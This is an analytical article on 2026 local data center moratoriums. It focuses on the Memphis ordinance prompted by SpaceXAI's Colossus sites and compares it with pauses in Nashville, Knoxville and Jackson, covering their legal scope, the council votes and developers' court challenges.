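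The word "primarily" would have excluded a hospital with a server room, but the definition still covered a small building where a bank keeps its backup servers. Read literally, it could also have applied to a telephone exchange, though the council was surely not worried about those. An advantage of having no threshold is that a developer can't escape the rule by dividing a large project into several small ones. Still, Colossus 1 alone runs at about 340 MW, so even a 100 MW threshold would have covered a project like the ones that upset the council while excluding the bank's building.

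A better reason to include the surrounding equipment was that much of the noise and air pollution residents complained about comes from fans and turbines rather than servers. SpaceXAI's turbines do more than supply backup power, but the term "supporting infrastructure" would presumably cover them.

The phrase "supporting infrastructure" could also have delayed the water recycling plant, one of the few projects that environmentalists wanted finished. Protect Our Aquifer wanted SpaceXAI to give a detailed schedule and a completion date for it. A plant built to cool a data center is arguably supporting infrastructure, so the moratorium might have held it up if it needed any new permits. City staff would have had good reason to avoid that reading. An explicit exemption for equipment that reduces pollution or water use would have been safer, though 77% of the texts in *Moratorium Nation* have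 no exemptions.

### Who sponsored it

Every report names Council Chairwoman Jana Swearengen-Washington and Councilman JB Smiley Jr. as sponsors, but they differ on the third. The day before the meeting, the Memphis Flyer and *Pass Memphis's Data Center Moratorium Now*, a petition supporters created the same day, named Yolanda Cooper-Sutton. After the meeting, the Memphis Flyer named Jerri Green instead, as did Word In Black's *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom* (2026).

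Green is very likely correct. The Flyer said in its first article that few details were available yet, but quoted from the ordinance in its second. The petition adds little support for Cooper-Sutton because it probably took the sponsors' names from the first article, which has the same quotation from State Representative Justin Pearson and the same list of Tennessee moratoriums.

Cooper-Sutton would have been a natural sponsor. At a committee meeting in 2025, she told a company representative, "Your boss does not do good business", and Smiley cut off her microphone for getting personal. She then cast the only vote against selling land to the company for its water plant. She may have been involved in an early draft, but that did not affect the result on August 18, when all 13 members voted for the ordinance.

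### How it would have applied to four sites

The ordinance would have let Colossus 1 keep running. Wittenberg and 512 Pixels both reported that it would not affect existing data centers, and Protect Our Aquifer, which supported the pause, accepted that it would not "close or reverse" them. The pause would have applied to new projects, even on industrial land, because the ordinance's title covered building permits as well as zoning approvals.

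It is less clear whether the ordinance would have blocked alterations to Colossus 1. In the winter of 2025–26 the company replaced the chillers there with cooling towers, and such work normally requires permits. The moratorium was on new data centers, which suggests that staff could have approved new cooling equipment for an existing one. But the ordinance defined cooling systems as part of a data center, and its title suspended permits for "associated infrastructure", so staff could also have refused. The moratorium before the council of Norman, Oklahoma, in June avoided this uncertainty by explicitly covering expansions, according to the City of Norman's *Consideration of Adoption, Rejection, Amendment, and/or Postponement of Ordinance O-2526-70* (2026). Under either reading of the Memphis ordinance, SpaceXAI could have replaced old processors with newer ones, as long as the work needed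 no permit.

If another company had received a building permit in July 2026 but hadn't started work, it could probably have gone ahead. The ordinance's title referred to issuing permits, not revoking them, and Tennessee's Vested Property Rights Act of 2014 generally lets a developer build under the rules in force when the local government approved its development plan or, if it needed no plan, its building permit.

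The company might still have run into trouble later. Developers of large projects often get their permits in stages, so it might have had a permit for the building but not for the substation or generators, which the ordinance also defined as parts of a data center. On a strict reading, the company might have had to wait a year to power the building after putting it up. It would have had a good argument that its vested rights covered the whole project, but it might have had to go to court to make it. Savannah's ordinance includes provisions on vested rights and criteria for exceptions, which make such disputes less likely. The published wording from Memphis doesn't make clear whether its ordinance had similar provisions.

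Owning land gives a developer much less protection than holding a permit. If SpaceXAI had wanted to start another building on its own land in Whitehaven during the pause, it would have needed the same approvals as anyone else, and the city would have turned its application away. The definition of a data center covered a "campus", so the company's lawyers might have argued that the whole campus was a single existing data center and that one more building didn't make it new. That argument would have been weak, since the definition also covered "any building" and the sponsors were plainly trying to stop this kind of construction.

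Minihard, the fourth data center, was already well under way, so the company presumably had a building permit for it, though this isn't certain because the company had run gas turbines without a permit. If it had a building permit, the ordinance would probably not have stopped the project that prompted it. Swearengen-Washington said the pause would let the city analyze the fourth data center's environmental impact, according to Word In Black. The city could have done the analysis but would have had little power to act on the results for that building.

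The ordinance would not have applied in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. The AI Now Institute reports that one data center project, which it doesn't name, had already moved from Memphis across the state line after local pushback. It points out that the same people still breathe the air and drink the water, and argues for a national moratorium partly on those grounds. On the day of the ordinance's first reading, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, called for an 18-month moratorium in Tennessee, Georgia, Florida and the Carolinas. That regional pause might not have been enough, because it left out Mississippi.

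### The arguments for and against

Smiley's main complaint was that SpaceXAI had withheld information from the council and residents. "We can't say we represent people if we're not doing our job," he told the August meeting. But the company probably didn't break any zoning rule by keeping quiet, so his complaint is mostly an argument for changing the code. The company may not have been the only one keeping quiet. At the second reading, Houston asked the council to ban city officials from signing nondisclosure agreements, which can prevent them from telling residents about projects they know of.

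The sponsors had a stronger case when they said that Memphis lacked suitable rules. Smiley said the city didn't regulate data centers' distance from schools and neighborhoods, their noise or their investment in the community. Swearengen-Washington, who said a pause "does give us time and a voice", also wanted community benefit agreements, training programs and hiring commitments.

The Memphis Flyer reported that on August 18 the council was also due to vote on how to spend the tax money from SpaceXAI's first site. To address some of the consequences of having no rules, the plan included $100,000 for environmental monitoring and $20,000 for air conditioners, fans, filters and air purifiers for people living nearby. The petition argued that communities shouldn't have to wait for a company to build and then make repairs afterward. Air purifiers are a poor substitute for a buffer zone, which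 is much easier to require before construction than after it.

Pearson called the proposal "an important step in the right direction" and said that SpaceXAI had built the fourth data center "right under our noses". His strongest evidence, however, was about the power and drinking water that existing sites use, which the pause would not have reduced. That evidence supports strict rules, but it supports a pause only if more data centers would otherwise have been built before the rules were in place. That was a reasonable fear, given how fast SpaceXAI builds.

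Protect Our Aquifer argued that the pause should last a full year, describing it as "12 months to write the rules that should have existed for over two years". It asked for minimum standards on water sources, air pollution, public notice and community benefits. It also wanted the council to give voting seats to affected residents, alongside experts from different industries. This would take longer than having staff draft an ordinance, but Wade told members on September 1 that a framework like the one a colleague had just presented could "move the ball down the road faster than a year". The group had shown that the city needed rules, but it was less clear that writing them would take all 12 months.

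The Greater Memphis Chamber opposed the pause. It argued that other communities turn data centers away because they lack the power, water, infrastructure or logistics to support them. The Chamber said that Memphis has these resources and that a moratorium would give up this advantage when it was greatest.

The claim about power and water is hard to accept as it stands. SpaceXAI brought in gas turbines because it didn't want to wait for the grid, and its water recycling plant had stalled. The argument about leverage is also weaker than it looks. If Memphis has resources that developers can't easily find elsewhere, most of them would still want to build there a year later, on the city's terms. The city didn't have much leverage to lose if a one-year delay would drive them away.

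A better argument for the Chamber was that the industry moves fast and Mississippi is close. AI companies were deciding in 2026 where to put their next few gigawatts of capacity, and a year-long pause is a long wait for a company that can fill a building with chips in four months. SpaceXAI could have built in Southaven instead, and Memphis would then have lost the tax revenue while some of its residents still lived with the noise and exhaust. That risk is real, but it applies to permanent rules as well as to a pause, and a city that treated it as decisive could never regulate a data center more strictly than its neighbor does.

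Councilwoman Janika White asked whether the moratorium might expose the city to lawsuits. The developer DC Blox had already sued Nashville in federal court, claiming that that city's moratorium and other actions unlawfully targeted the company. The Memphis ordinance applied to every developer, which would have made such a claim harder to prove. But Smiley had said publicly that he proposed it because of what one company was building, and SpaceXAI's lawyers would have quoted that statement in a lawsuit.

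## How the one-year proposal became a 135-day pause

All 13 members supported the moratorium on August 18 despite White's question about lawsuits, Word In Black reported. The proposal had first appeared on a published agenda only days earlier. It still needed two more readings, so a yes vote at this stage mostly kept it under consideration.

The sponsors had also made the proposal easy to support, both for members who welcomed SpaceXAI and for those who wanted it gone. The Memphis Flyer reported that the sponsors described it as a way to regulate expansion on the city's own terms and said it was not "anti-business."

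### Rival plans on September 1

The moratorium passed again on its second reading two weeks later. By then, some members had begun to push back, according to *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (Hardiman, 2026). Two of them proposed rules for data centers, and others tried to delay those proposals through procedure.

Councilman Philip Spinosa Jr. presented his plan to the Planning and Zoning committee. The Memphis Flyer reported that it covered environmental standards, infrastructure costs for utility customers, water security, protection of residents, local economic participation and permanent jobs. Spinosa compared the spread of data centers to the space race and argued that Memphis could benefit more from them. "We have not exercised our leverage to benefit the entire community," he said, as quoted in Word In Black's *Memphis may pause its AI boom then start it right back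 up* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Chamber of Commerce had cited the city's leverage as a reason not to pause.

Spinosa's plan would not have stopped construction while the city worked out the details. He called it "a first step" that would establish principles, which left specific rules, such as how loud a fan may be or how far it must stand from a house, to be written later. Until the council passed those rules in an ordinance, developers could still have applied under the old code, and Tennessee's vested rights law might have kept their projects under that code for years.

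Councilman Jeff Warren proposed a more specific plan, which would ban data centers whose cooling evaporates large amounts of water or draws heavily on local supplies. He also called for public disclosure, penalties and enforcement for future expansions. "We don't want to be a data center desert," he said. His ban would probably have ruled out another site like Colossus 1, which has evaporative cooling towers, but not one like Colossus 2, which relies on air. That would have protected the aquifer, but air cooling generally uses more electricity and makes more noise, so people living near the next site might have had more trouble sleeping.

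Some supporters of the moratorium saw these plans as a way around it. Community organizer Amber Sherman told the council that Spinosa had answered a clear request for a pause with a framework "we didn't ask for". She accused the council of trying to appease businesses and donors, and asked why its members, especially the white ones, so often disregarded what the community wanted. Word In Black noted that Spinosa represents a predominantly white district.

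Councilwoman Yolanda Cooper-Sutton said the proposed rules failed to address the placement of data centers in Black communities. (Word In Black called her a cosponsor of the moratorium by this point, so she may have signed on after the first reading.) Her objection was the more substantial one, because limits on water use or emissions can reduce a data center's effect on nearby residents but don't determine where it is built. That depends mainly on where the city has industrial land and whether a data center may go there without a council vote. Cooper-Sutton had been working on her own framework with Shelby County Commissioner Erika Sugarmon, but she said the council had told her she couldn't move forward with it.

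Council attorney Allan Wade advised that rules would make a pause unnecessary, so the rival plans threatened the moratorium. Wade didn't say that the one-year moratorium was illegal, and the Flyer reported that he also saw it as a way to give the city time to develop a framework like Spinosa's. Word In Black stressed his advice that the council could grant residents their pause and then end it by passing rules.

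Both readings are fair, and the order of events mattered most. Residents would lose little by giving up the pause if the council quickly adopted strong rules, but they would get little in return if the rules were weak. That may be why some members tried to delay the two plans.

### The fight at City Hall and the mayor's order

The final vote came on October 20, seven weeks after the second reading. Gainor and Reiss report that around October 6, a meeting about data centers set off protests and a fistfight at City Hall, and people called the police.

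On Friday, October 9, Mayor Paul Young issued an executive order for a 90-day working group to develop guidelines for data centers, according to The Daily Memphian's *Young orders 90-day data center review*. *Mayor Paul Young Signs Order for 90-Day Data Center Study* (Johnson, 2026) lists the group's subjects as land use and neighborhood protections, infrastructure, air quality, water and the aquifer, energy and utility costs, and noise.

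The list resembles Spinosa's but omits his headings on jobs and local economic participation. It adds noise, one of the residents' main complaints, and land use, which could let the group take up Cooper-Sutton's concern about location. The council can write rules on land use and noise itself, and it has some influence over water and utility bills through Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city-owned utility. But the utility buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, and air regulators oversee turbine emissions.

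Cardozo reported that the mayor would appoint the experts who carry out the study and that the city's chief operating officer would lead it. The process is also meant to inform the public about how large data centers work and how they might affect the community. Protect Our Aquifer had asked in August for a larger public role, with voting seats for residents directly affected by data centers. Young could still appoint some of those residents, but this arrangement leaves that decision to him.

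The order probably weakened the case for a long pause, because supporters had said the city needed a year to write rules and the mayor was now promising recommendations in about three months. But it strengthened the case for a short one. Announcing a study in October without a pause would have given developers a list of rules they might want to avoid and until at least January to file under the old code.

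### The two votes on October 20

A large crowd came to the council chambers on October 20 to support the one-year moratorium, West Kentucky Star reported. CBS News called the meeting heated. The one-year proposal failed on a 6-6 tie, and the council then passed the 135-day pause by 7-5.

The Daily Memphian's *How the City Council voted on data centers* described the measures as a pair of moratorium proposals. Cardozo called the shorter one an amendment, which would explain how it could become law that night. A new ordinance would have needed three readings, but an amended version of an ordinance that had already passed two needed only the third.

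Since all 13 members had voted yes in August, the tie means six had changed their votes by October. Their most likely reasons had been public for weeks. Spinosa and Warren had argued for regulating data centers without turning them away, and White had worried about lawsuits. The Chamber wanted a no vote, and the mayor's study gave members a way to oppose a long pause without defending the existing rules. None of this shows how a particular member voted, since someone could favor Spinosa's framework and still want a year to work on it.

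The 135-day pause got seven votes, the smallest possible majority on the 13-member council. That was one more than the longer pause got, so at least one member who hadn't supported the longer pause voted for the shorter one. Some of the five no votes may have come from members who wanted no pause, and others from members who thought 135 days was too short to be useful.

Johnson's report for the Memphis Flyer the next day, *Community Members React to Failed Data Center Moratorium Vote*, led with the defeat, although the city had just adopted its first data center moratorium. People who had spent two months asking for a one-year pause could naturally see the result as a defeat.

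### How long the rejected pause would have lasted

News reports disagree about what the council rejected.

| Source | Date | Length of the rejected pause |
|---|---|---|
| Gainor (CNN) | October 20, before the vote | Up to a year |
| Gainor and Reiss (CNN) | October 20, after the vote | 18 months |
| CBS News | October 20, after the vote | One year |
| The Daily Memphian's *City Council votes down data center pause* | After the vote | Indefinite |
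| Cardozo | October 22 | One year |
| West Kentucky Star | October 22 | 18 months |
| Building Design+Construction | November 2 | One year |

The August proposal was clearly for one year. The 18-month figure probably reflects a change to the text before the final vote, or a provision that reporters hadn't noticed earlier. The best evidence is that CNN changed its figure. Gainor wrote "up to a year" on the morning of October 20 and, with Reiss, 18 months that night. Gainor would have had little reason to change the figure unless the meeting had produced a different one. West Kentucky Star's article, from the news service The Center Square, also gave 18 months. Both outlets could have confused the Memphis proposal with the 18-month regional pause that the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy called for in August, but it would be odd for two newsrooms to make that mistake.

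The proposal may have been for a one-year pause that the council could extend by six months, which would fit most of the reports. CBS would then have given the basic term and CNN the maximum, and Greenwood's description of "at least a year" would also fit. An amendment may instead have lengthened the pause to 18 months, but then CBS, Cardozo and Building Design+Construction all used an outdated figure.

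The newspaper that had followed the proposal most closely called the pause "indefinite," which is harder to explain. The pause might have been renewable more than once or have lasted until the city adopted rules. A pause with no limit is unlikely, since the council's attorney had warned against one seven weeks earlier.

A one-year pause adopted on October 20 would have lasted until October 2027, and an 18-month pause until April 2028. Even the one-year pause would have ended more than seven months after the date the council chose.

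### What the council adopted

The adopted measure, Substitute Ordinance No. 5982, suspends new data center applications through March 5, 2027, according to Cardozo. The pause runs 135 days from October 21, the day after the vote. Its length may have come from the mayor's order, since a 90-day study followed by 45 days of work on an ordinance adds up to exactly 135 days.

The adopted pause is shorter than the August proposal, and its scope may be narrower too. According to its title, the August proposal would have stopped the city from accepting, processing, approving or issuing permits, so it would have frozen applications already on file. Cardozo described the adopted pause as a suspension of new applications, while West Kentucky Star described it as a halt on approvals.

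Suppose a developer filed a complete application on October 19. If the ordinance stops only new applications, staff can keep reviewing the project, and the city might approve it in December under the old code. If the ordinance stops approvals, the developer has to wait until March and may then face new rules. Developers had two months to file between the first reading and the final vote, so whether the ordinance stops applications or approvals could matter more than the length of the pause.

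Cardozo reported that the study is meant to produce recommendations for large-scale and hyperscale data centers. If the substitute kept the August definition of a data center, which had no minimum size, the pause also covers much more than the study does. A bank that wants a small building for its backup servers would then have to wait for rules that may never apply to it. Because the pause lasts only four and a half months, the harm from such a broad definition is limited.

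The pause doesn't affect Colossus 2 in Whitehaven, because the city had already approved its permits. Cardozo referred to the whole "complex", which probably includes Minihard, the building that led Smiley to propose the moratorium. Epoch AI expects SpaceXAI to finish the third building on that campus early in 2027, so the project that started the dispute may be complete before the pause ends.

Young defended the council's decision on October 21. He said the city needed to stop approving new projects until it had controls in place, whether that took 135 days or a year. He acknowledged the frustration of residents who had hoped for a longer pause and said the city could extend it if necessary.

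### The timetable from October to March

The 90 days in the mayor's order end on January 7, 2027. As of December 5, 2026, the working group had about a month left, and the pause had three months left.

If the study finishes on time, the council will have eight weeks to turn its recommendations into law. The moratorium was much simpler legislation, and it took nine weeks from first reading to last. The council can move faster, since its first two votes on the moratorium were two weeks apart, and three readings at that pace would take four weeks. But someone has to draft a zoning code change first, and it normally needs a planning commission hearing as well. Marshalltown, Iowa, ran into this problem near the end of its four-month pause.

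The city is more likely to finish on time if staff start drafting before the study ends. The council could, for example, require a special use permit for large data centers before March and set detailed noise and water standards later.

The council's other option is to extend the pause. Unless the adopted ordinance contains a quicker procedure, an extension would need three readings of its own, the first by about the beginning of February. Supporters would again need seven votes, the number the 135-day pause received. They might gain votes from members who had hesitated to approve a full year at once but would agree to a few more months for rules that were nearly ready, and lose votes from members who had accepted the first pause because it was short.

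If the council passes neither new rules nor an extension, the city will have to accept applications again on March 6 under the same code that let xAI move into the Electrolux factory.

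## What set off the pauses in Nashville, Knoxville and Jackson

Nashville's pause on data center permits expired on December 1, as Memphis's will in March. The Nashville council had passed new rules on the same night as the pause, so the city had rules to apply when it ended. During the pause, people in Nashville fought over whether those rules covered the one project that had caused the uproar.

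### A data center beside the zoo

The Atlanta developer DC BLOX wanted to build a data center on 24 acres next to the Nashville Zoo. WPLN News (2026), Nashville's public radio station, put the cost at more than $700 million, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1. The Nashville area already had at least two dozen data centers, including a 900-acre Meta site, according to the Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*. But this one would have been next to clouded leopards and other endangered animals. The zoo's petition against it drew more than 540,000 signatures, equal to about three-quarters of the city's population, though many signers surely live elsewhere. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor, and the country singer Brad Paisley also opposed the project.

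On July 7, nearly 200 people spoke in favor of restrictions before the Metro Council, the legislature of Nashville's combined city and county government. The council advanced four bills that night. Two, from Councilmember Rollin Horton, would set permanent rules for data centers. A third would pause permits while the city wrote rules, and the fourth, from Mayor Freddie O'Connell, would allow the city to take the land.

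WPLN pointed out that Horton's bills would make the pause moot. The council passed all three on July 21 anyway. Nashville Scene, a weekly newspaper, reported that the council approved the pause unanimously and that the pause stopped all data center permits until December 1. That is 133 days, although some local coverage calls it a six-month pause.

According to BTW Media, the permanent rules bar data centers larger than 500,000 square feet and require a special exception, with a public hearing, for smaller ones. They steer new facilities toward heavy industrial land at least half a mile from homes, schools and parks. They also restrict on-site gas turbines and require closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. Memphis residents have asked for many of these measures.

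With those rules in place, the pause was probably useful mainly for delaying projects that had a legal right to the old zoning rules. New zoning rules can't stop such a project, but a halt on every permit can hold it up for four months while the city looks for another way to block it.

### Taking the land

The other way was eminent domain, a government's power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner fair compensation. DC BLOX didn't yet own the site when O'Connell filed his bill. The company completed the $23 million purchase by July 20, the day before the council adopted the pause, Williams reported in *Data Center Company Pays $23 Million for Zoo-Area Site*. The council authorized the taking by 27 votes to 5 early on August 5, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026).

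Metro may have to convince a court that it has a public purpose for the land. The ordinance lists offices, warehouses, training and other departmental uses, according to Baxtel's *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo*. Those are ordinary public uses, and the site already has office buildings. Still, the mayor proposed the purchase to stop a data center, and the company's lawyers would surely ask whether Metro would want the offices otherwise. Courts tend to defer to governments on this question, so Metro's position looks fairly good.

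The price is a bigger drawback. A pause costs a city little beyond delayed tax revenue and perhaps legal fees, but taking this site would probably cost at least the $23 million that DC BLOX paid for it. The company could also argue that the land is worth more if it has a right to build a data center there.

The August vote authorized the taking but didn't complete it. In early December, O'Connell said Metro was still "very interested in the property," according to The Nashville Focal's *DC BLOX Faces Federal Court Deadline as Nashville's Eminent Domain Threat Looms* (2026).

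### The federal lawsuit

DC BLOX's subsidiary DCB Nashville sued Metro in federal court on August 11. It asked the court to strike down the new ordinances and award damages.

DC Blox argued, among other things, that its project had vested rights because it was already under way when the rules changed. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the city's zoning administrator had found a data center acceptable under the zoning in force when the company applied.

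The company also claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule that a government must have a legitimate reason for treating similar parties differently. It called the moratorium "a targeted attack" and cited public comments by O'Connell and Councilmember Courtney Johnston. Capital Analytics Associates' *Nashville business news today* reported that the company also accused Metro of processing permits for another data center while freezing the company's. If true, that is better evidence than the comments, since the pause was supposed to cover every data center. But Metro would need only a rational reason for the difference, and a court might well accept protecting a zoo's endangered animals as one.

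U.S. District Judge Eli Richardson dismissed the suit in early October. One of his reasons was that the company had been inconsistent about what type of property interest it was asserting, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The property interest is central to such cases. The Constitution forbids a government to take property without compensation or to deprive anyone of it without due process, so a company that makes either claim has to say what property it lost.

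DC BLOX could have based a case on the land, a building permit, or a right to have its application judged under the old rules. It still owned the land and could use it for something else, and it didn't have a building permit. The right to be judged under the old rules was the most promising basis, but it depended on a disputed reading of Tennessee law.

Accounts differ on how much of the suit Richardson dismissed. *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026) says both that he dismissed the lawsuit and that he dismissed three of its nine claims. *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* (Akers) says the court "largely dismissed" it, which is probably the safest description. The dismissal was without prejudice, and Byrom reported that the company had 21 days to try again.

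Richardson also refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which could have lifted the pause while the case continued. That refusal probably mattered more than the dismissal, because the pause had less than two months left and a court was unlikely to rule on a new complaint in that time.

West Kentucky Star reported on October 22 that the company said it would amend its complaint. The case was still open in December. The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) described a hearing scheduled for December 1 as an appeal of the dismissal. That is probably a mistake, since appeals go to a higher court and this hearing was before a single federal judge. The hearing more likely concerned what the company could still argue in the original case, which had another deadline on December 7.

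### When a project is safe from new rules

The argument over vested rights moved faster at the Board of Zoning Appeals, the Metro body that reviews decisions by zoning staff. Zoning administrator Joey Hargis explained his decision in a November 10 letter to the board. He had first classified the project as an office, after early discussions with the company in March. He reclassified it as a warehouse when he received floor plans on July 17, four days before the council passed its new rules.

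The old code had no category for a purpose-built data center, so Hargis used the closest one, describing the plan as "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers." The site's zoning allowed both offices and warehouses, and he concluded that state law required him to apply the rules in force when the company filed. He still supported the new rules, telling the board, "I love this ordinance" (The Nashville Focal, *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo*, 2026).

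Johnston and the zoo challenged Hargis's decision. Bill Herbert, who represented the zoo and had once held Hargis's job, argued that a developer has no vested right until the city issues a building permit, which it hadn't done here. He also said the city had rejected the company's site plan in June. Johnston objected that Hargis's reading would protect incomplete applications, saying a developer could draw a snowman and call it a site plan.

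DC BLOX's attorney, Doug Sloan, called Herbert's argument "legal gymnastics." He said the company was "vested in a use" and didn't need a permit to be protected.

On December 3 the board sided with the zoo. Its chair, Ross Pepper, called the state law "weirdly written." Tennessee's 2014 act generally protects approved plans and permits, but WPLN reported that the legislature had recently amended the law, and that a developer could now argue that filing for a permit was enough. Hargis's reading would protect a developer who files before a city changes its rules, while the board's would let the city apply new rules if it adopts them before issuing a permit.

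The new rules don't allow a data center on the site, so the ruling blocks the project for now. The company can appeal to Davidson County Chancery Court, but said after the hearing that it hadn't decided whether it would.

If filing an application is enough to keep a project under the old rules, any company that applied in Memphis before the council's final vote may also be able to keep them, whatever the council passes by March. A Nashville zoning board's decision doesn't bind Memphis, but a state appeals court ruling could settle the question for both cities.

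Some community groups wanted Nashville to extend its pause, citing concerns about enforcement and the environment, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Expires as Council Advances Decommissioning Bill* (2026). The council let the pause expire and moved ahead with a bill that would require operators to plan for closing their facilities. Permanent rules were already in force, so it would have been harder to justify an extension as time to write them.

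### Knoxville acts with nothing pending

Knoxville adopted its pause with much less drama on July 7, the night of the long hearing in Nashville. Mayor Indya Kincannon asked for one year without permits or construction for large data centers, and the council agreed. The City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced the pause alongside a riverfront redevelopment plan and solar panels for five city buildings.

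The city called the pause "a proactive step" because no one had proposed a new data center. Its planners and the joint city-county planning agency are using the year to recommend changes to the zoning code, which doesn't specifically define data centers.

The announcement does not define "large" in megawatts or square feet. It mentions noise and excess use of electricity and water, but without a number, staff would have to decide which projects the pause covers, and a developer whose project fell close to their cutoff could reasonably complain. The vagueness matters little while no one is applying, but the DC BLOX case shows how quickly that can change and how much can then depend on how an official classifies a building.

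Knoxville's approach gives developers far fewer grounds to sue. No company had filed an application that might have given it vested rights, and none could easily claim that the city was singling it out.

### Jackson hears from Southaven

Jackson, the capital of Mississippi, had no data centers within its limits either, but it had many nearby. Amazon was building two campuses in neighboring Madison County and a smaller site in Clinton, and another developer had announced a $6 billion project in Rankin County.

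On May 19 the city council considered a six-month pause. Jason Haley and Shannon Samsa had driven three hours from Southaven, where they live near the gas turbines that power SpaceXAI's data centers around Memphis. The Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported that Haley played the council a recording of what he hears at home. He warned that every city expects to protect its residents better than the last one did, and that companies "use every loophole" once they have permission to build.

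The testimony seems to have influenced the council. Councilman Kevin Parkinson called the Southaven facility "probably the worst data center in the entire country," but he thought data centers could be an opportunity for Jackson. Council President Brian Grizzell said neighboring governments were writing rules only after projects had started, and he didn't want people to say the same of Jackson.

Councilman Ashby Foote, citing a confidential memo from the city attorney, said the moratorium might count as a zoning change, which in Mississippi requires 15 days' notice of a public hearing. The city had given notice on May 5, one day too late. Councilwoman Tina Clay argued that the council was making policy and could do the zoning later, but the council voted 4-2 that night to postpone the decision until it had clearer legal advice.

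The city then held hearings on June 22, July 6 and July 14. At the first hearing, it promised to delay zoning changes and permits for data centers until it had regulations, so an informal pause began three weeks before the legal one.

On July 14 the council passed the six-month moratorium 5-2, the Mississippi Free Press reported. It first voted unanimously to exempt land next to the airport, so developers could still apply in that one area. Parkinson also proposed cutting the pause to 60 days, since the council could change the length at any time. Only he and Foote voted for that. Clay preferred to start with 180 days and shorten the pause if the work went quickly, because she expected a 60-day limit to be hard to extend.

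Foote and the council's new president, Vernon Hartley, cast the two votes against the moratorium. Foote said that data centers might not be perfect economic development but could bring the city "millions of dollars". Clay replied that the city had controlled its spending and could be financially stable without data centers.

Clay's answer doesn't fully address the argument, because a city with a balanced budget can still use more money. Pastor Ronnie Crudup Sr., who chairs the downtown development agency, told the council that Jackson was losing businesses and residents and would fall further behind its neighbors. But a six-month pause only delays the revenue unless developers go elsewhere in the meantime.

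Robert Ireland, a lawyer for a company interested in building in Jackson, told the council in May that there was "a finite window of opportunity" while the big companies chose their sites. He also urged the city to write standards without a pause, as nearby Ridgeland had done, and said there was time because "no one's about to put a shovel in the ground". The second argument weakens the first, because if no one was ready to build, a six-month pause would do his client little harm, as long as the city finished its rules on time.

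Ireland's client, Saxum Investment Company, was interested in land on the Forest Avenue Extension, in Clay's ward. Several speakers at the hearings talked about that site instead of the moratorium. Jackson acted before construction, but a possible project was already known, so its trigger falls somewhere between Nashville's and Knoxville's.

### How strong the developers' claims look

The reported arguments in Nashville are mostly about which projects a pause can apply to, and much less about whether a city may adopt one. Tennessee cities have zoning powers, and a pause is a temporary use of them. In practice, state law lets a city stop projects that haven't vested, and the two sides disagree about when a project vests.

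Developers elsewhere have had more success challenging a local government's power to impose a pause. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) describes how the company that sued Hill County, Texas, argued that Texas counties generally lack zoning authority. The county gave up its moratorium after two weeks, and the company settled its $100 million suit for only $100,000 in legal fees. In Imperial County, California, the developer argued that local opposition alone isn't the "current and immediate threat" an emergency ordinance requires. Neither argument would help much against a non-emergency ordinance passed by a Tennessee city.

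A developer with the right paperwork usually has its best claim in vested rights. ECO TIP West, which is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center in reliance on a county zoning permit that confirmed the use was allowed by right. If that is accurate, it has a stronger case than DC BLOX, which had a favorable opinion from a zoning official but no building permit.

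Claims that a pause takes property without compensation look weaker. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* that building pauses around Lake Tahoe lasting 32 months in total were not automatically a taking, though it suggested courts should be more skeptical of pauses longer than a year. A landowner can still win on particular facts, but that would be hard with a pause of 133 days, as in Nashville, or six months, as in Jackson.

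Due process claims can challenge the fairness of the procedure or the reasonableness of the rule, and a city can more easily get the procedure wrong. Jackson nearly adopted its pause with notice one day too short, which would have given a developer a simple way to attack it. The two-month delay annoyed supporters but probably made the law much safer from challenge.

Even a developer that wins in court may not get its project. In a company's earlier case against Metro Nashville, Cottrell, writing for the Tennessee Court of Appeals, upheld a ruling that several ordinances were unconstitutional. But she also upheld the trial court's refusal to grant damages or an injunction, because the company's interest in the land was too limited. The company did get its attorney's fees. DC BLOX is in a better position because it now owns its site, but it would lose that advantage if Metro took the land.

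### Pausing before a project arrives

Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to data center projects, observed in September that approaches like Knoxville's are becoming more common. Developers may therefore find a pause already in force even in a place with no history of opposition.

Many of these governments were reacting to projects in neighboring communities, before any had reached their own. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August after developers approached nearby communities. Jackson belongs in this group, and in a way so does every city whose residents have heard about Memphis.

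Pausing before a developer applies avoids most of the vested rights problem, but it also removes some of the pressure to finish the new rules. When an application is pending, the developer, and perhaps a judge, will ask when the rules will be ready. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, gave itself 18 months with no project pending. Independence County, Arkansas, paused data centers through 2031, citing limits on its water supply. That is far longer than it takes to write a zoning code, and a developer there would have a better case than DC BLOX that the pause was really a ban.

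## What the pauses in Tulsa, Minneapolis, Seattle and Savannah covered and exempted

The pauses that the four cities adopted in 2026 would have treated a 15 MW data center in an empty 250,000-square-foot warehouse differently. A company could have applied for permits in Seattle, because the project was too small for that city's pause to cover. Savannah and Tulsa would have rejected the project. In Minneapolis, the outcome would have depended on whether the warehouse was downtown.

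### Tulsa spares Project Anthem

Tulsa's council voted unanimously on March 25 to pause data center construction for nine months. The original proposal was a 365-day halt on accepting, processing and issuing building permits for data centers, with a process for exceptions and appeals (City of Tulsa, 2026). Because it dealt with building permits, developers could apparently still request rezoning during the pause.

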